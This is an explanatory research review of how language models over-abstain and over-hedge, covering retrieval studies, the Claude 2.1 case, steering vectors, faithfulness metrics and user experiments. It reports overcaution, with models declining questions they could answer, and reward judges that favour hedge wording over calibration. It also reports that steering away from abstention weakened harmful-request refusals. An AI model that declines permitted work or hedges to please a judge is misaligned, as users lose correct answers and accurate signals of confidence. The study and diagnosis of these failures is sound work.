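*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* measured this on Qwen2.5 7B. The paper first used repeated answers without documents to find which questions the model could answer, then asked again with ten passages in the prompt. The irrelevant passages resembled the question in wording or meaning, as mistaken search results would.

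| Documents supplied | Known questions declined | Known questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 21.7% |
| Ten irrelevant passages | 35.5% | 50.0% |
| One relevant and nine irrelevant passages | 0% | 1.3% |

A single relevant passage eliminated the problem. But the irrelevant passages caused wrong answers even more often than abstentions, so simply banning abstention would probably turn many of the "I don't know" replies into wrong answers.

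An instruction to use only the supplied text increases abstention. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on 37 distinct questions, mostly about famous subjects. Answering from memory, the model was right in 83.7% of 147 runs. With three true but irrelevant passages and an instruction to answer only from the context, it declined to answer in all 147. With the passages the search returned, it was right 77.6% of the time and declined 12.2%. For instance, it correctly answered from memory that the American football player Colin Kaepernick had played for the San Francisco 49ers, but replied "Not enough information" when the passages didn't mention it.

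Llama was following its instructions, so whether this is a fault depends on the product. A tool that answers questions about a company's policies should decline when those policies don't cover the question. In a general assistant, the same behaviour withholds correct answers for no benefit.

Models decline much less when they may also use their own knowledge. *DeclineCraft* gave 27 models questions about the video game Minecraft, along with five passages from a wiki. Some models were tested both with and without step-by-step thinking, making 40 set-ups in total, and 37 of these attempted more than 95% of the answerable questions. The passages led some models to attempt more of these questions, raising GPT-5 mini's rate from 76.0% to 97.6%. The search found the passage with the answer 91% of the time, so these results mostly reflect successful retrieval. When the prompt instead restricted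 models to the supplied text, they declined many answerable questions.

Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking switched off was the most cautious of the 40 set-ups, attempting only 78.7%. Switching thinking on raised attempts to 96.0% and accuracy, counting partly correct answers as half, from 56.8% to 69.7%. The extra 17.3 points of attempts added 12.9 points of accuracy, so the model was right on roughly three quarters of the questions it had previously declined. This is strong evidence of over-abstention at λ = 1, though thinking may also have helped the model find some answers. However, with thinking on, it correctly declined only 73.7% of the unanswerable questions, down from 87.7%.

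Retrieved text can also trigger safety refusals. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) found that Llama 3 8B refused harmless questions much more often when the retrieved passages contained harmful material. Prompting the model to guess would not address this cause.

### Falling back on memory or searching again

*Toward Robust RALMs* (2024), a study of language models with imperfect retrieval, points out that when a model detects that its documents lack the answer, the system could answer from memory or search again instead of declining.

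When *DeclineCraft* let models request up to two further searches, average accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%, while correct abstention on unanswerable questions fell from 56.4% to 46.4%. More passages on related subjects seem to give a model more material for a plausible wrong answer.

Letting the model fall back on memory looks more promising. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* compares the model's uncertainty with and without the retrieved documents to judge whether it could already answer and whether the documents helped. The system considers abstaining only if neither source seems to support an answer. With ten irrelevant passages and no fine-tuning, the model declined 77.0% of known questions under an ordinary uncertainty threshold and 28.2% under this method. The share of all questions that it either answered correctly or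 rightly declined rose from 43.7% to 52.3%. The method needs several sampled answers both with and without the documents, and the test covered only the hardest case, where every passage was irrelevant.

### The Claude 2.1 case

A model can also decline to answer even when the prompt contains the answer. In late 2023, testers hid a sentence in a very long collection of unrelated text and asked Anthropic's Claude 2.1 about it. Claude often replied that the documents did not contain enough information.

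Anthropic explained in a December 2023 post, *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*, that the model was reluctant to answer from a single sentence that looked out of place in a long document. The company had trained it on long documents to make fewer unsupported claims. Starting Claude's reply with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:" raised its score on questions about such sentences from 27% to 98%. The model could therefore already find the sentence, and its low score was due to caution.

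Although Claude 2.1 is long obsolete, making a model quote the relevant passage before it answers is still a useful diagnostic. If this corrects the answer, better search won't help, because the passage was already in the model's context.

### A default of declining

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces features (patterns of activity that correspond to recognizable concepts) inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. It reports a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question. When the model recognizes a familiar name, other features activate and suppress this default, which suggests that familiar names affect whether the model answers.

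The model recognizes Michael Jordan's name and answers "basketball" when asked which sport he plays, but it declines to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model made up a sport for him.

The researchers mainly used this mechanism to explain hallucinations, which can occur when a name is familiar enough to switch off the default but the model lacks the particular fact. The same mechanism could cause over-abstention if a model has stored a fact about someone obscure but the name is too unfamiliar to switch off the default. This fits the high abstention rates on obscure subjects, though the experiment did not test it.

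### Steering a model towards or away from abstention

Lim and colleagues changed abstention directly, by adding a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal activity. At each layer, a model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, or vector. Let h(x) be the vector at the end of prompt x. For each of three question sets, they calculated

Δ = average h(x) over unanswerable questions − average h(x) over answerable questions.

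One set has passages that lack the answer, another has unsolvable maths problems, and the third has questions with false premises. The three differences are scaled to equal length, and singular value decomposition then gives the single direction v that best fits all three. In these models, v is almost identical to the simple average of the three.

While the model writes its reply, the method replaces h with h + αv at one layer for every word or word fragment. A positive α pushes the model towards abstaining and a negative α towards answering. Lim and colleagues used separate questions to choose the layer and strength, and picked the smallest strength that gave nearly the full effect without garbling more than 10% of replies. As a control, they steered each model with the same strength in one random direction.

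The table shows how often the models abstained, with the random-direction result in parentheses. The TriviaQA rows use questions on which the model had not abstained before, and the unanswerable rows use questions on which it had always abstained.

| Test | Before | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding v, TriviaQA | 0% | 88% (6%) | 91% (13%) | 93% (1%) |
| Adding v, small talk | 8–14% | 90% (10%) | 64% (4%) | 86% (4%) |
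| Subtracting v, unanswerable questions | 100% | 10% (64%) | 22% (80%) | 19% (58%) |

Adding the direction made the models decline about nine in ten trivia questions, although no trivia questions went into building it. In casual conversation, Llama normally answered "Hey man, what's up?" with "Not much, just here to help", but after steering it objected that there was no earlier conversation or context. The direction therefore seems to carry a general tendency to withhold, not just a signal that the model lacks an answer.

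The control matters most when the abstention direction is subtracted. Steering Gemma in a random direction reduced its abstentions from 100% to 58%, about half the drop from subtracting the abstention direction. Some of these abstentions were probably borderline and would have changed under almost any disturbance.

The main test of subtraction used questions that the models should decline, where a lower abstention rate means more unsupported answers, so it does not show whether subtraction helps an over-cautious model. On small talk, where abstaining is never appropriate, subtraction cut abstention from 14% to 0% for Llama, from 8% to 2% for Qwen and from 8% to 0% for Gemma. With 50 prompts per model, those changes amount to three to seven replies each. Lim and colleagues did not test whether subtraction recovers facts that a model knows but wrongly withholds. Subtraction also weakened the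 models' refusals of harmful requests, so anyone who uses it would need to retest safety.

### What to check when a deployed model declines too much

The checks below start with the cheapest and leave changes to the model itself until last.

1. **Look at the raw reply.** If a confidence filter or a reviewing step replaced an answer with "I don't know", the model did not decline. The developer should adjust that step, for a filter by resetting its threshold.
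2. **Read a sample of the declined replies.** Separate real abstentions from safety refusals and from hedged answers that a grading program has misclassified. If safety refusals are common, look for harmful material in the retrieved text.
3. **Force the model to answer the declined questions.** If the share it gets right is below the confidence threshold, the system needs better knowledge more than it needs boldness.
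4. **Remove cautious wording one piece at a time.** This includes abstention instructions, warnings about errors, requests for a confidence rating and any rule to answer only from the supplied text. Where the model allows it, also compare results with thinking on and off.
5. **Vary the documents.** Ask the same questions with no documents, with the retrieved documents, and with a passage known to contain the answer.
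6. **Change the model only if the problem remains.** Fine-tuning has at least some evidence behind it as a way to recover withheld facts. Steering doesn't yet.

The results of step 5 point to different repairs:

| No documents | Retrieved documents | Correct passage supplied | Likely cause and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Declines | Correct | The search misses the passage and the model won't use its memory. Improve the search or allow a fallback. |
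| Declines or wrong | Declines | Correct | The model lacks the fact. Improve the search. |
| Correct or declines | Declines | Declines | The model distrusts or overlooks the passage. Have it quote the relevant sentence first. |

A developer who tests a model without documents for comparison has to remove any instruction to answer only from the supplied text, or the model may decline every question. Hintsanen gave GPT-4o 100 general questions with an empty context and an instruction to abstain when evidence was insufficient, and the model declined all of them.

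After each change, the developer should also retest questions that the system ought to decline. The tool-use benchmark *AgentAbstain* pairs each task that a model should carry out with a nearly identical one that it should not, and gives credit only if the model handles both correctly. A model that always acts or always declines therefore scores zero. The best of 17 models handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. A developer can build similar pairs by taking a question from the system's own logs and removing the one fact or passage needed to answer it.

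## Finding hedges that do not track the model's confidence

A model can answer every question it should and still hedge too much. To detect this, a tester has to compare how confidently each answer is worded with how consistently the model gives that answer when asked repeatedly. Counting words such as "possibly" isn't enough, because a hedge is appropriate when the model is unsure.

### Comparing wording with repeated answers

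Most work on this problem builds on a method from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* For short answers, it works like this:

1. Ask each question once, with the product's usual instructions, and keep the reply.
2. Ask the same question 20 more times in separate conversations.
3. Have a judge model compare each new answer with the first. "Hawaii" and "Honolulu" agree as Barack Obama's birthplace because they don't contradict each other. The share of answers that don't contradict the first is the model's confidence.
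4. Have a judge rate the first reply's decisiveness from 0 to 1, meaning how likely a reader would think the answer is to be true, going only by the wording.
5. Subtract decisiveness from confidence. A positive gap means the model hedged too much, and a negative gap means it hedged too little.

The judge in step 4 needs a scale that matches phrases like "likely" to levels of confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) bases its scale on research into how people interpret these phrases. On this scale, "possible" means a confidence of 0.4 to 0.55, "likely" 0.55 to 0.7, "quite likely" 0.7 to 0.8, "very likely" 0.8 to 0.9, and "certain" above 0.9.

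The judge's ratings need checking against human ones. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found that scores from the 2024 set-up correlated at only 0.21 with human ratings of the same hedges. A revised prompt and a different judge raised the correlation to 0.67.

With 20 samples, the confidence estimate has a standard error of about 0.11 when the model is evenly split, so a gap of 0.1 on one answer means little. The 2024 judge prompt also counts a reply that avoids the question as not contradicting anything. If ten of the 20 replies are "Canberra" and ten decline to answer, the confidence is 1.0, so a tester should count the replies that decline separately.

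Other ways of estimating confidence can give different results for the same text. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) compared three of them on models that reason at length. Decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with confidence estimated from word probabilities, but at only 0.10 with confidence estimated from repeated sampling.

### The faithfulness score

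Yona, Aharoni and Geva combine the two ratings into a faithfulness score. For a reply that makes n claims,

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × sum over claims of |decisiveness − confidence|.

Suppose a model names Canberra as Australia's capital every time, so its confidence is 1.0, but words the answer as "I think it might be Canberra". The 2024 prompt gives "I think" a decisiveness of 0.8, and "might" weakens it further, so say the judge rates the reply at 0.6. Its faithfulness is 1 − |0.6 − 1.0| = 0.6. The table compares this reply with three others:

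| Wording | Confidence | Decisiveness | Faithfulness | Confidence minus decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's Canberra" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| "I think it might be Canberra" | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| "I think it might be Canberra" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

The second and fourth replies get the same score, although one hedges too much and the other too little. Identifying excessive hedging therefore requires the signed gap in the last column as well as the score.

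The score does not depend on whether the answer is correct. A model that always answered "Sydney" without a hedge would also score 1.0. Yona, Aharoni and Geva defend this choice by noting that a model can report how consistent its answers are even when it can't tell which ones are true. In a later paper, Yona and colleagues call confident errors "honest mistakes" that only better knowledge can fix. This is a reasonable way to judge the wording, but confident errors still leave readers with false beliefs, so testers should measure accuracy too.

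### A model can score well by hedging everything

Yona, Aharoni and Geva compare models using a score they call cMFG. They sort a model's answers into ten bands of confidence, average the faithfulness within each band, and then average the bands. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, because its faithfulness on each answer equals its confidence in that answer, which averages 0.5 across the bands.

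A model can score above the 0.5 baseline by hedging every answer equally, even though readers then can't use the hedges to tell which answers to doubt. If every answer has the same decisiveness d, the average gap between decisiveness and confidence across the confidence bands is about (d² + (1 − d)²)/2, and the score is one minus that gap. Putting "I think" before every answer (d = 0.8) therefore scores about 0.66, and a middling hedge on every answer (d = 0.5) scores about 0.75.

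These values help interpret the published scores. Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten sets of questions, and no model averaged more than 0.62, even with the best of several prompts for each set. Testers who use cMFG should also report the correlation between decisiveness and confidence across answers, because a blanket hedge cannot raise it.

Asking for hedges can also make a model decline more often. In the 2024 experiments, models declined 10% of questions when told to hedge uncertain answers, up from 1% without that instruction. cMFG excludes declined questions, so the score would not reflect this increase.

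A model might still use hedges consistently but in its own way, for example by saying "perhaps" whenever its confidence is about 0.9. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this by averaging the confidence behind each phrase for 13 models. The averages were similar across phrases. Their standard deviation was 16% of their mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

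The phrases also changed meaning between tasks. When Liu and Cohan used GPT-5's phrases to predict its confidence, the average error was 0.11 on new questions from the same set and 0.26 on other sets. The ranking of each model's phrases by confidence was fairly consistent across tasks, but mostly because unhedged answers ranked highest. Leaving those answers out cut the rank correlation between tasks from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B, so for such a model, whether it hedges is more informative than which phrase it uses.

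### Hedges on right and wrong answers

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, examined the hedges that models add without being asked. They gave five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in one that left out the main subject. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for instance, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined on about a third of the incomplete questions. The published percentages imply these counts for the answers they did attempt:

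| | Hedged | Not hedged | Total | Share hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 128 | 390 | 518 | 24.7% |
| Correct | 72 | 579 | 651 | 11.1% |
| Share wrong | 64.0% | 40.2% | 44.3% | |

The models gave three quarters of their wrong answers without a hedge. They also hedged 72 correct answers, which gave readers a reason to doubt those answers. A uniform increase or decrease in hedging would reduce one of these problems and worsen the other.

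The hedges carried some information about which answers were wrong, but their AUROC was 0.56, barely above chance. A system that hid every hedged answer would lose 72 correct answers and avoid 128 errors. That is 0.56 correct answers lost for each error avoided, compared with 1.26 if it hid answers at random. It would still show the other 390 errors.

The incomplete questions don't explain the weak result. On the complete questions alone, the models hedged 22.3% of wrong answers and 8.2% of correct ones. On the incomplete questions, they hedged 27.3% of wrong answers and 16.4% of correct ones.

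Some of the 72 hedges on correct answers may have reflected real uncertainty, because a model can be unsure and still guess correctly. Sadi and colleagues planned to ask questions repeatedly, which would have helped identify those hedges, but did not. They also grouped "likely" with plain statements, so some answers in the "not hedged" column contain mild hedges. The results show that hedges were a poor guide to errors, but not how often the models hedged more than their own confidence warranted.

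### How preference training spreads hedges

Preference training can make a model hedge more if the judge that picks the better reply in each pair favors cautious wording. The model can then learn the wording without getting better at recognizing doubtful answers.

In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) traced this effect in models that describe images. They started with a public set of reply pairs that GPT-4V had rated. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred replies contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. They then used direct preference optimization to train LLaVA-1.5 7B, an older open model, on such ratings.

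Across three tests, the number of hedges more than doubled, from 1,874 to 4,263. "Seems to be" and its variants rose from 100 to 407, "likely" from 140 to 362, and "appears to be" from 798 to 1,681, while "possibly" rose only from 481 to 593. On one test, the share of replies with at least one hedge rose from 77% to 100%. The hedge totals are raw counts, so longer replies could explain part of the rise.

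On one of the tests, the training also lowered the share of replies that mentioned something absent from the image, from 35.6% to 32.7%. But Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues lowered it to 17.2% by choosing the preferred replies according to how well the model's internal activity for the text matched its activity for the image. Those preferred replies contained almost exactly as many hedges as the rejected ones. The model trained this way mentioned slightly less of what was in the images, but the result suggests that training can reduce errors without rewarding hedges.

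### Whether judges reward hedges

Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues edited 96 of LLaVA's replies to test the judges directly. They changed phrases such as "there is" to "there appears to be", added an opening about "the visual information in the image", and added a sentence of filler at the end. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 all scored the edited replies higher on average, by 0.17 to 0.20 points on averages of 2.1 to 2.4.

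The experiment can't separate the effect of the hedges from that of the opening and the filler. Some of the reward may also have been deserved, because the judges had found invented content in 56% to 64% of the original replies, and a false claim does less harm with "appears to be" than without it.

An earlier study, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), found the opposite bias. All the judges it tested, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for phrases about confidence, and they penalized expressions of uncertainty more heavily. *BiasReducer* (2026) lists a preference for assertive wording and a preference related to cautious wording as separate biases to check for in reward models, which score replies during training.

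People may want something different from what reward models favour. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models favoured vague statements more than human raters did. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues wrote prompts that tell a model to reflect on its confidence before it answers. Human raters preferred the resulting replies over replies to a simple request to express uncertainty 83% of the time. Both kinds of prompt asked for uncertainty, so the result suggests that people value hedges that match the model's confidence, not that they like hedging in general.

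The direction of the bias varies, so a developer should test the judge before training on its scores. For example, the developer can collect answers the model gives consistently and answers it often contradicts, then have the judge score each with and without the same hedge. If the hedge raises the score in both groups, training will probably add it to every answer. If it lowers the score in both, training will probably remove useful warnings.

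### Reasoning training and cautious language

Training a model to reason at length can also add hedges. Gani and colleagues compared two small models with versions fine-tuned on long worked solutions from DeepSeek's R1. On graduate-level questions, Llama 3.1 8B's decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, yet its internal confidence rose slightly on both measures they used. Qwen2.5 7B's decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while its confidence rose slightly on one measure and fell by 0.09 on the other.

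The fine-tuned models wrote more hesitant and self-questioning text without a matching drop in confidence. These ratings cover the reasoning steps, where "wait, maybe" can be a normal part of checking an idea. They matter most for products that show the reasoning to users. A developer who shows only the final answer should rate that answer separately.

### Fine-tuning hedges to match confidence

Eikema and colleagues trained models to choose hedges that match the models' confidence. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions and measured how often the answers agreed. They then added a phrase matching that level of agreement to each answer and fine-tuned the model on the results. The method doesn't require the correct answers, because it trains the model to match its hedges to its own consistency.

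In one version, another language model wove the hedge into the sentence ("It is very likely that Woody Allen directed..."). A second version added the hedge at the end, and a third predicted the confidence as a number. The results for OLMo 2 13B on PopQA were:

| Version | cMFG | Correct answer present |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 23.6% |
| Original, asked to hedge | 0.58 | 24.9% |
| Hedge woven in | 0.78 | 21.9% |
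| Hedge at the end | 0.73 | 23.1% |
| Confidence as a number | 0.81 | not reported |

The gains carried over to two other sets of questions, and accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points. But putting the same middling hedge on every answer would give a cMFG of about 0.75, so cMFG alone does not prove that these hedges track confidence. The highest-scoring version never predicted a confidence above 0.80 on the 932 test questions, so it could not mark an answer as one the model was sure of.

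That version and the one with woven-in hedges did worst relative to the original model on answers where the model was highly confident, making those answers sound less certain than they should have. Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. If the original model always sounds certain and its confidence in an answer is C, the gap between its decisiveness and its confidence is 1 − C. The tuned model can have a larger gap only if it hedges so much that its decisiveness falls below 2C − 1. This is possible only when C is above 0.5, and the loss can be largest when C is 1.

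The number of losses is more informative. The version with woven-in hedges did worse than the original on 94 of the 932 questions, and the numerical version did worse on 120. If tuning left the model's confidence unchanged, about 10% and 13% of answers, respectively, became too cautious. This harm is modest compared with the large overall gain, but it affects the answers that least need a hedge.

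At the low end of the scale, readers would take the phrases as denials, not hedges. For answers with a confidence of 0.1 or less, the training phrase was "impossible", which produces sentences like "It is impossible that X directed the film". About 54% of the answers with woven-in hedges fell into the "impossible" or "almost impossible" categories. The accuracy figures count a reply as correct if it contains the right name, even when the sentence denies it. A builder who copies this method would do better to express low confidence with wording such as "My best guess is X, but I'm very unsure", or to have the model abstain.

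### Long answers

A long reply can contain many claims, and the model may have low confidence in only one of them. A disclaimer at the top doesn't show which one. Adding "possibly" or "may have" to every claim doesn't either, and it makes the reply harder to read.

Here is an invented reply about the physicist Marie Curie:

> I may be mistaken, and sources can differ, but Marie Curie was possibly born in Warsaw and appears to have won two Nobel Prizes. She may have trained women to operate X-ray equipment during the First World War, perhaps about 150 of them. Please verify these details.

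Suppose repeated questioning shows that the model is sure of everything except the number 150, which half of its other answers contradict. The reply should then confine the doubt to that number:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won two Nobel Prizes. During the First World War, she trained women to operate X-ray equipment. There may have been about 150 of them, but I'm not sure of the number.

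The rewrite also splits one claim in two, so the doubt about the number no longer affects the statement that she trained the women. The table gives each claim's confidence and its decisiveness in three versions of the reply:

| Claim | Confidence | Hedges everywhere | No hedges | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Warsaw | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Won two Nobel Prizes | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
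| Trained women to operate X-ray equipment | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| About 150 women | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Faithfulness of the whole reply | | 0.625 | 0.875 | 1.0 |

The version without hedges scores fairly well even though it states the doubtful number as fact. With twenty claims instead of four, the same fault would lower the score only to 0.975. A tester should therefore report the largest gap in each direction as well as the average.

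Measuring confidence is also harder in long replies, because the repeated replies may leave a claim out. Suppose a claim appears in four of 20 other replies and none of the 20 contradicts it. Under the 2024 rule, its confidence is 1.0. Liu and colleagues instead ask whether each reply supports the claim and count an unclear verdict as half a contradiction. If the judge finds the other 16 replies unclear, the confidence is 0.6. Asking a separate question about each claim, such as "How many women did Marie Curie train to operate X-ray equipment?", avoids this problem but takes more queries.

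The judge that rates decisiveness should see the whole reply, since a claim taken out of context loses any disclaimer in another sentence. The developer can then test whether a disclaimer is useful by moving it to the top of other replies. If it would fit any of them equally well, it gives the reader no information about this one, and the developer can replace it with a hedge on the doubtful claim.

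Sometimes the uncertainty is about the question rather than the answer. If a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, "perhaps November 2001" suggests that the model is unsure of the date, but the real problem may be that the premiere and the general release had different dates. "If you mean the premiere, 4 November 2001" makes that ambiguity clear. When Sadi and colleagues tested models on incomplete questions, only 27 of 471 attempts stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing.

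## Deciding whether to answer plainly, hedge or decline

A model whose best answer to a question has a 60% chance of being right can state that answer plainly, hedge it or decline to answer. The scoring rule used so far covers only plain answers and abstentions, because it assumes that readers believe any answer they get. Readers may rely on a hedged answer, check it or ignore it, so the value of the hedge depends on what they do.

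### The argument for hedging

Yona and colleagues make their case with a group of answers in which a model has well-calibrated 60% confidence. A model that must avoid errors has to withhold them all, so users lose 60 correct answers out of every 100. If it gives all 100 with a suitable hedge, users get the 60 correct answers and a warning that any of the 100 could be wrong.

Yona and colleagues define a hallucination as a confident error. By that definition, a wrong answer with an honest hedge is a hypothesis for the reader to consider rather than a hallucination. They compare the model to a doctor, whom patients trust because the doctor distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis, not because the doctor knows everything.

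The argument matters mainly when the error penalty λ is fairly high, because below 1.5 a model that follows the scoring rule gives all 100 answers anyway. At higher penalties it would decline them, but the 40 wrong answers also do more harm. Calling the answers hypotheses reduces that harm only if the hedge changes what readers do.

If a model puts the same hedge on 100 answers and 60 are correct, the hedge can help a reader with limited time decide to check those answers rather than ones the model is more confident in. It can't help the reader tell which 40 are wrong. Even the first use requires hedges to track the model's confidence, and most models' hedges track it poorly.

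Yona and colleagues argue that developers already have strong incentives to make models more knowledgeable, and that a model will always get some questions at the edge of its knowledge. This is their reply to critics who might worry that work on honest uncertainty will draw effort away from adding knowledge.

### The arguments for plain answers and for declining

Many people want a definite answer. Constant hedging slows them down and can make a model look incompetent, especially in fast work such as coding. Yona and colleagues respond that their proposal doesn't cover creative work, and that a model writing a long reply can flag only the doubtful date or line of code. Selective flagging avoids needless hedges on things the model is sure of, but it doesn't help with a one-line reply, where the doubtful claim is the whole answer.

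Declining makes the most sense when readers would act on an answer even if it were hedged, or when a single error would be very harmful. For medical diagnosis, Mohamadi and colleagues suggest a penalty of 100 for a wrong answer, which puts the confidence threshold for answering at 99%. With a penalty that high, hedging would be better than declining only if the hedge stopped almost every reader from relying on a wrong answer.

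A reader who gets no answer still needs one, and may guess or turn to a worse source. Declining also withholds a possible answer that the reader could have checked, and checking an answer is often quicker than finding one from scratch. Whether the benefits of answering outweigh the risk of a wrong answer depends on how readers respond to hedges, which researchers have tested in experiments.

### What readers do with a hedge

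*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studies a puzzle that a person and an AI solve together. The person sees a target pattern and tells the AI which pieces to place. The AI sees the 24 available pieces but not the target. If two of the pieces are pink spirals, the AI can't tell which one the person means by "the pink spiral piece".

The researchers showed recordings of such exchanges to 210 people in the UK, who took the role of the person giving instructions. For each move by the AI, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, they chose whether to accept it, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. The AI had picked the right piece on only about 36% of these moves. Each participant saw one of five versions:

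| What participants saw | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message with a precise description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, plus hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, plus hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message, with the AI's board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% |

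Participants could not tell right moves from wrong ones with the original messages. A precise description helped even without a hedge, because participants could compare it with their own instruction.

In the version that hedged only wrong moves, the researchers used the true answers to place the hedges, which no deployed system could do. They hedged about half of the wrong moves, and acceptance of those moves fell from 59% to 34%. Participants still accepted about a third of the moves they were correctly warned about, which is a strong argument for declining when errors would do serious harm.

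A real system has to place hedges using its own uncertainty. When the researchers did this, acceptance of correct moves fell by 18 points compared with the description alone, while acceptance of wrong moves fell by only 7. Neither change was statistically significant (p = 0.09 for the 18-point fall), so the experiment suggests but doesn't establish that such hedges can do harm. Acceptance of the correct moves that received a hedge dropped from 87% to 49%, though the researchers did not test that difference.

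If people took the model's own hedges at face value, they would reject about 6.7 more correct moves and 4.4 more wrong ones per 100 moves, which is a net benefit only if the penalty λ is above 1.5. With hedges placed using the true answers, they would reject 1.8 more correct moves and 13.2 more wrong ones, which is a net benefit at almost any penalty.

The model's hedges did so badly because they were almost unrelated to whether its moves were wrong. On the moves in this experiment, its uncertainty predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance. Of the moves it hedged, 69% were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves. The result is therefore evidence against badly placed hedges, but not against hedging by a model whose uncertainty better predicts its errors. Even on the full set of recorded moves, the AUROC was only 0.65. Adding similar-looking pieces to the board raised the error rate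 from 19% to 50% but hardly raised the model's uncertainty.

Earlier experiments also found that showing a system's uncertainty changes how much people rely on it more readily than it improves their decisions. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues found that people who saw a system's confidence scores accepted its high-confidence recommendations more often, but didn't make better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the system. In 2024, Kim and colleagues found that people were less confident in answers that began "I'm not sure, but..." than in answers stated confidently, and accepted them less often.

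Later papers disagree about whether hedging makes readers more accurate. Poelitz and colleagues say the experiment by Kim and colleagues showed no gain in accuracy. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites the same experiment, along with a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can improve trust, satisfaction and accuracy.

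The effect of a warning also depends on where it appears. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty shown for individual words or word fragments, for the relations an answer states, and for the whole answer. Word-level marks made people agree with the AI more often but did not help them detect errors. Marks on relations led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. Marks on the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final decisions.

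These findings complicate the advice to flag only the doubtful detail, because readers may assume that someone has checked the unmarked details. A developer who adds hedges to specific details should test whether readers catch more errors, as well as whether they like the result.

### How readers react to "I'm unable to answer"

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied abstention with 599 people in the United States. Each person rated 18 replies that the researchers had prepared to general questions on subjects such as health, law and geography. Some replies were correct and some were wrong. In four of the five versions of the experiment, some replies said only that the AI was unable to answer.

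Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with wrong ones and least satisfied with abstentions. On a five-point scale, correct answers scored about 0.75 points higher than wrong ones, while answers of both kinds together scored about 1.9 points higher than abstentions. Satisfaction evidently depended more on getting an answer than on whether it was correct, even though participants rated the wrong answers as less accurate.

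Explaining why the AI had abstained improved satisfaction only when abstentions were rare. Some participants saw a short explanation, either that the AI had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted. When the AI declined two of the 18 questions, explanations raised satisfaction with the abstentions from 1.23 to 1.91. When it declined four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. Explanations are therefore unlikely to make up for a model declining too often.

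People disliked individual abstentions but did not rate the system as a whole lower because of them. The exception was people with a strong general preference for definite answers, who rated the system that never declined about 0.4 points higher than the others. These people were also worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, so giving them bolder answers would expose them to errors they were less likely to notice.

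Participants did not think that answers from a system that sometimes declined were more accurate, and in this experiment they weren't. The abstentions replaced equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, so half of the answers participants saw were wrong in every version. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would trust a system more if it became more reliable by declining questions it would have answered wrongly.

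The participants also had nothing to lose from a wrong answer, so their ratings measure which replies people like rather than which serve them best. Nahar and colleagues warn that using such ratings as a training reward may teach a model to guess. Neither this experiment nor the puzzle experiment let participants compare a plain answer, a hedged answer and an abstention, so the choice among the three still depends partly on reasoning rather than experimental results.

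### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) introduces a version organized around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes one of them, honesty and transparency, as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

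By that standard, a model should not present a 60%-confident answer as certain. But a hedge and an abstention can both be truthful, so the value alone doesn't determine which to use. Another of the five values, supporting people's ability to understand and choose for themselves, somewhat favors hedging, because a hedged answer gives the reader something to weigh.

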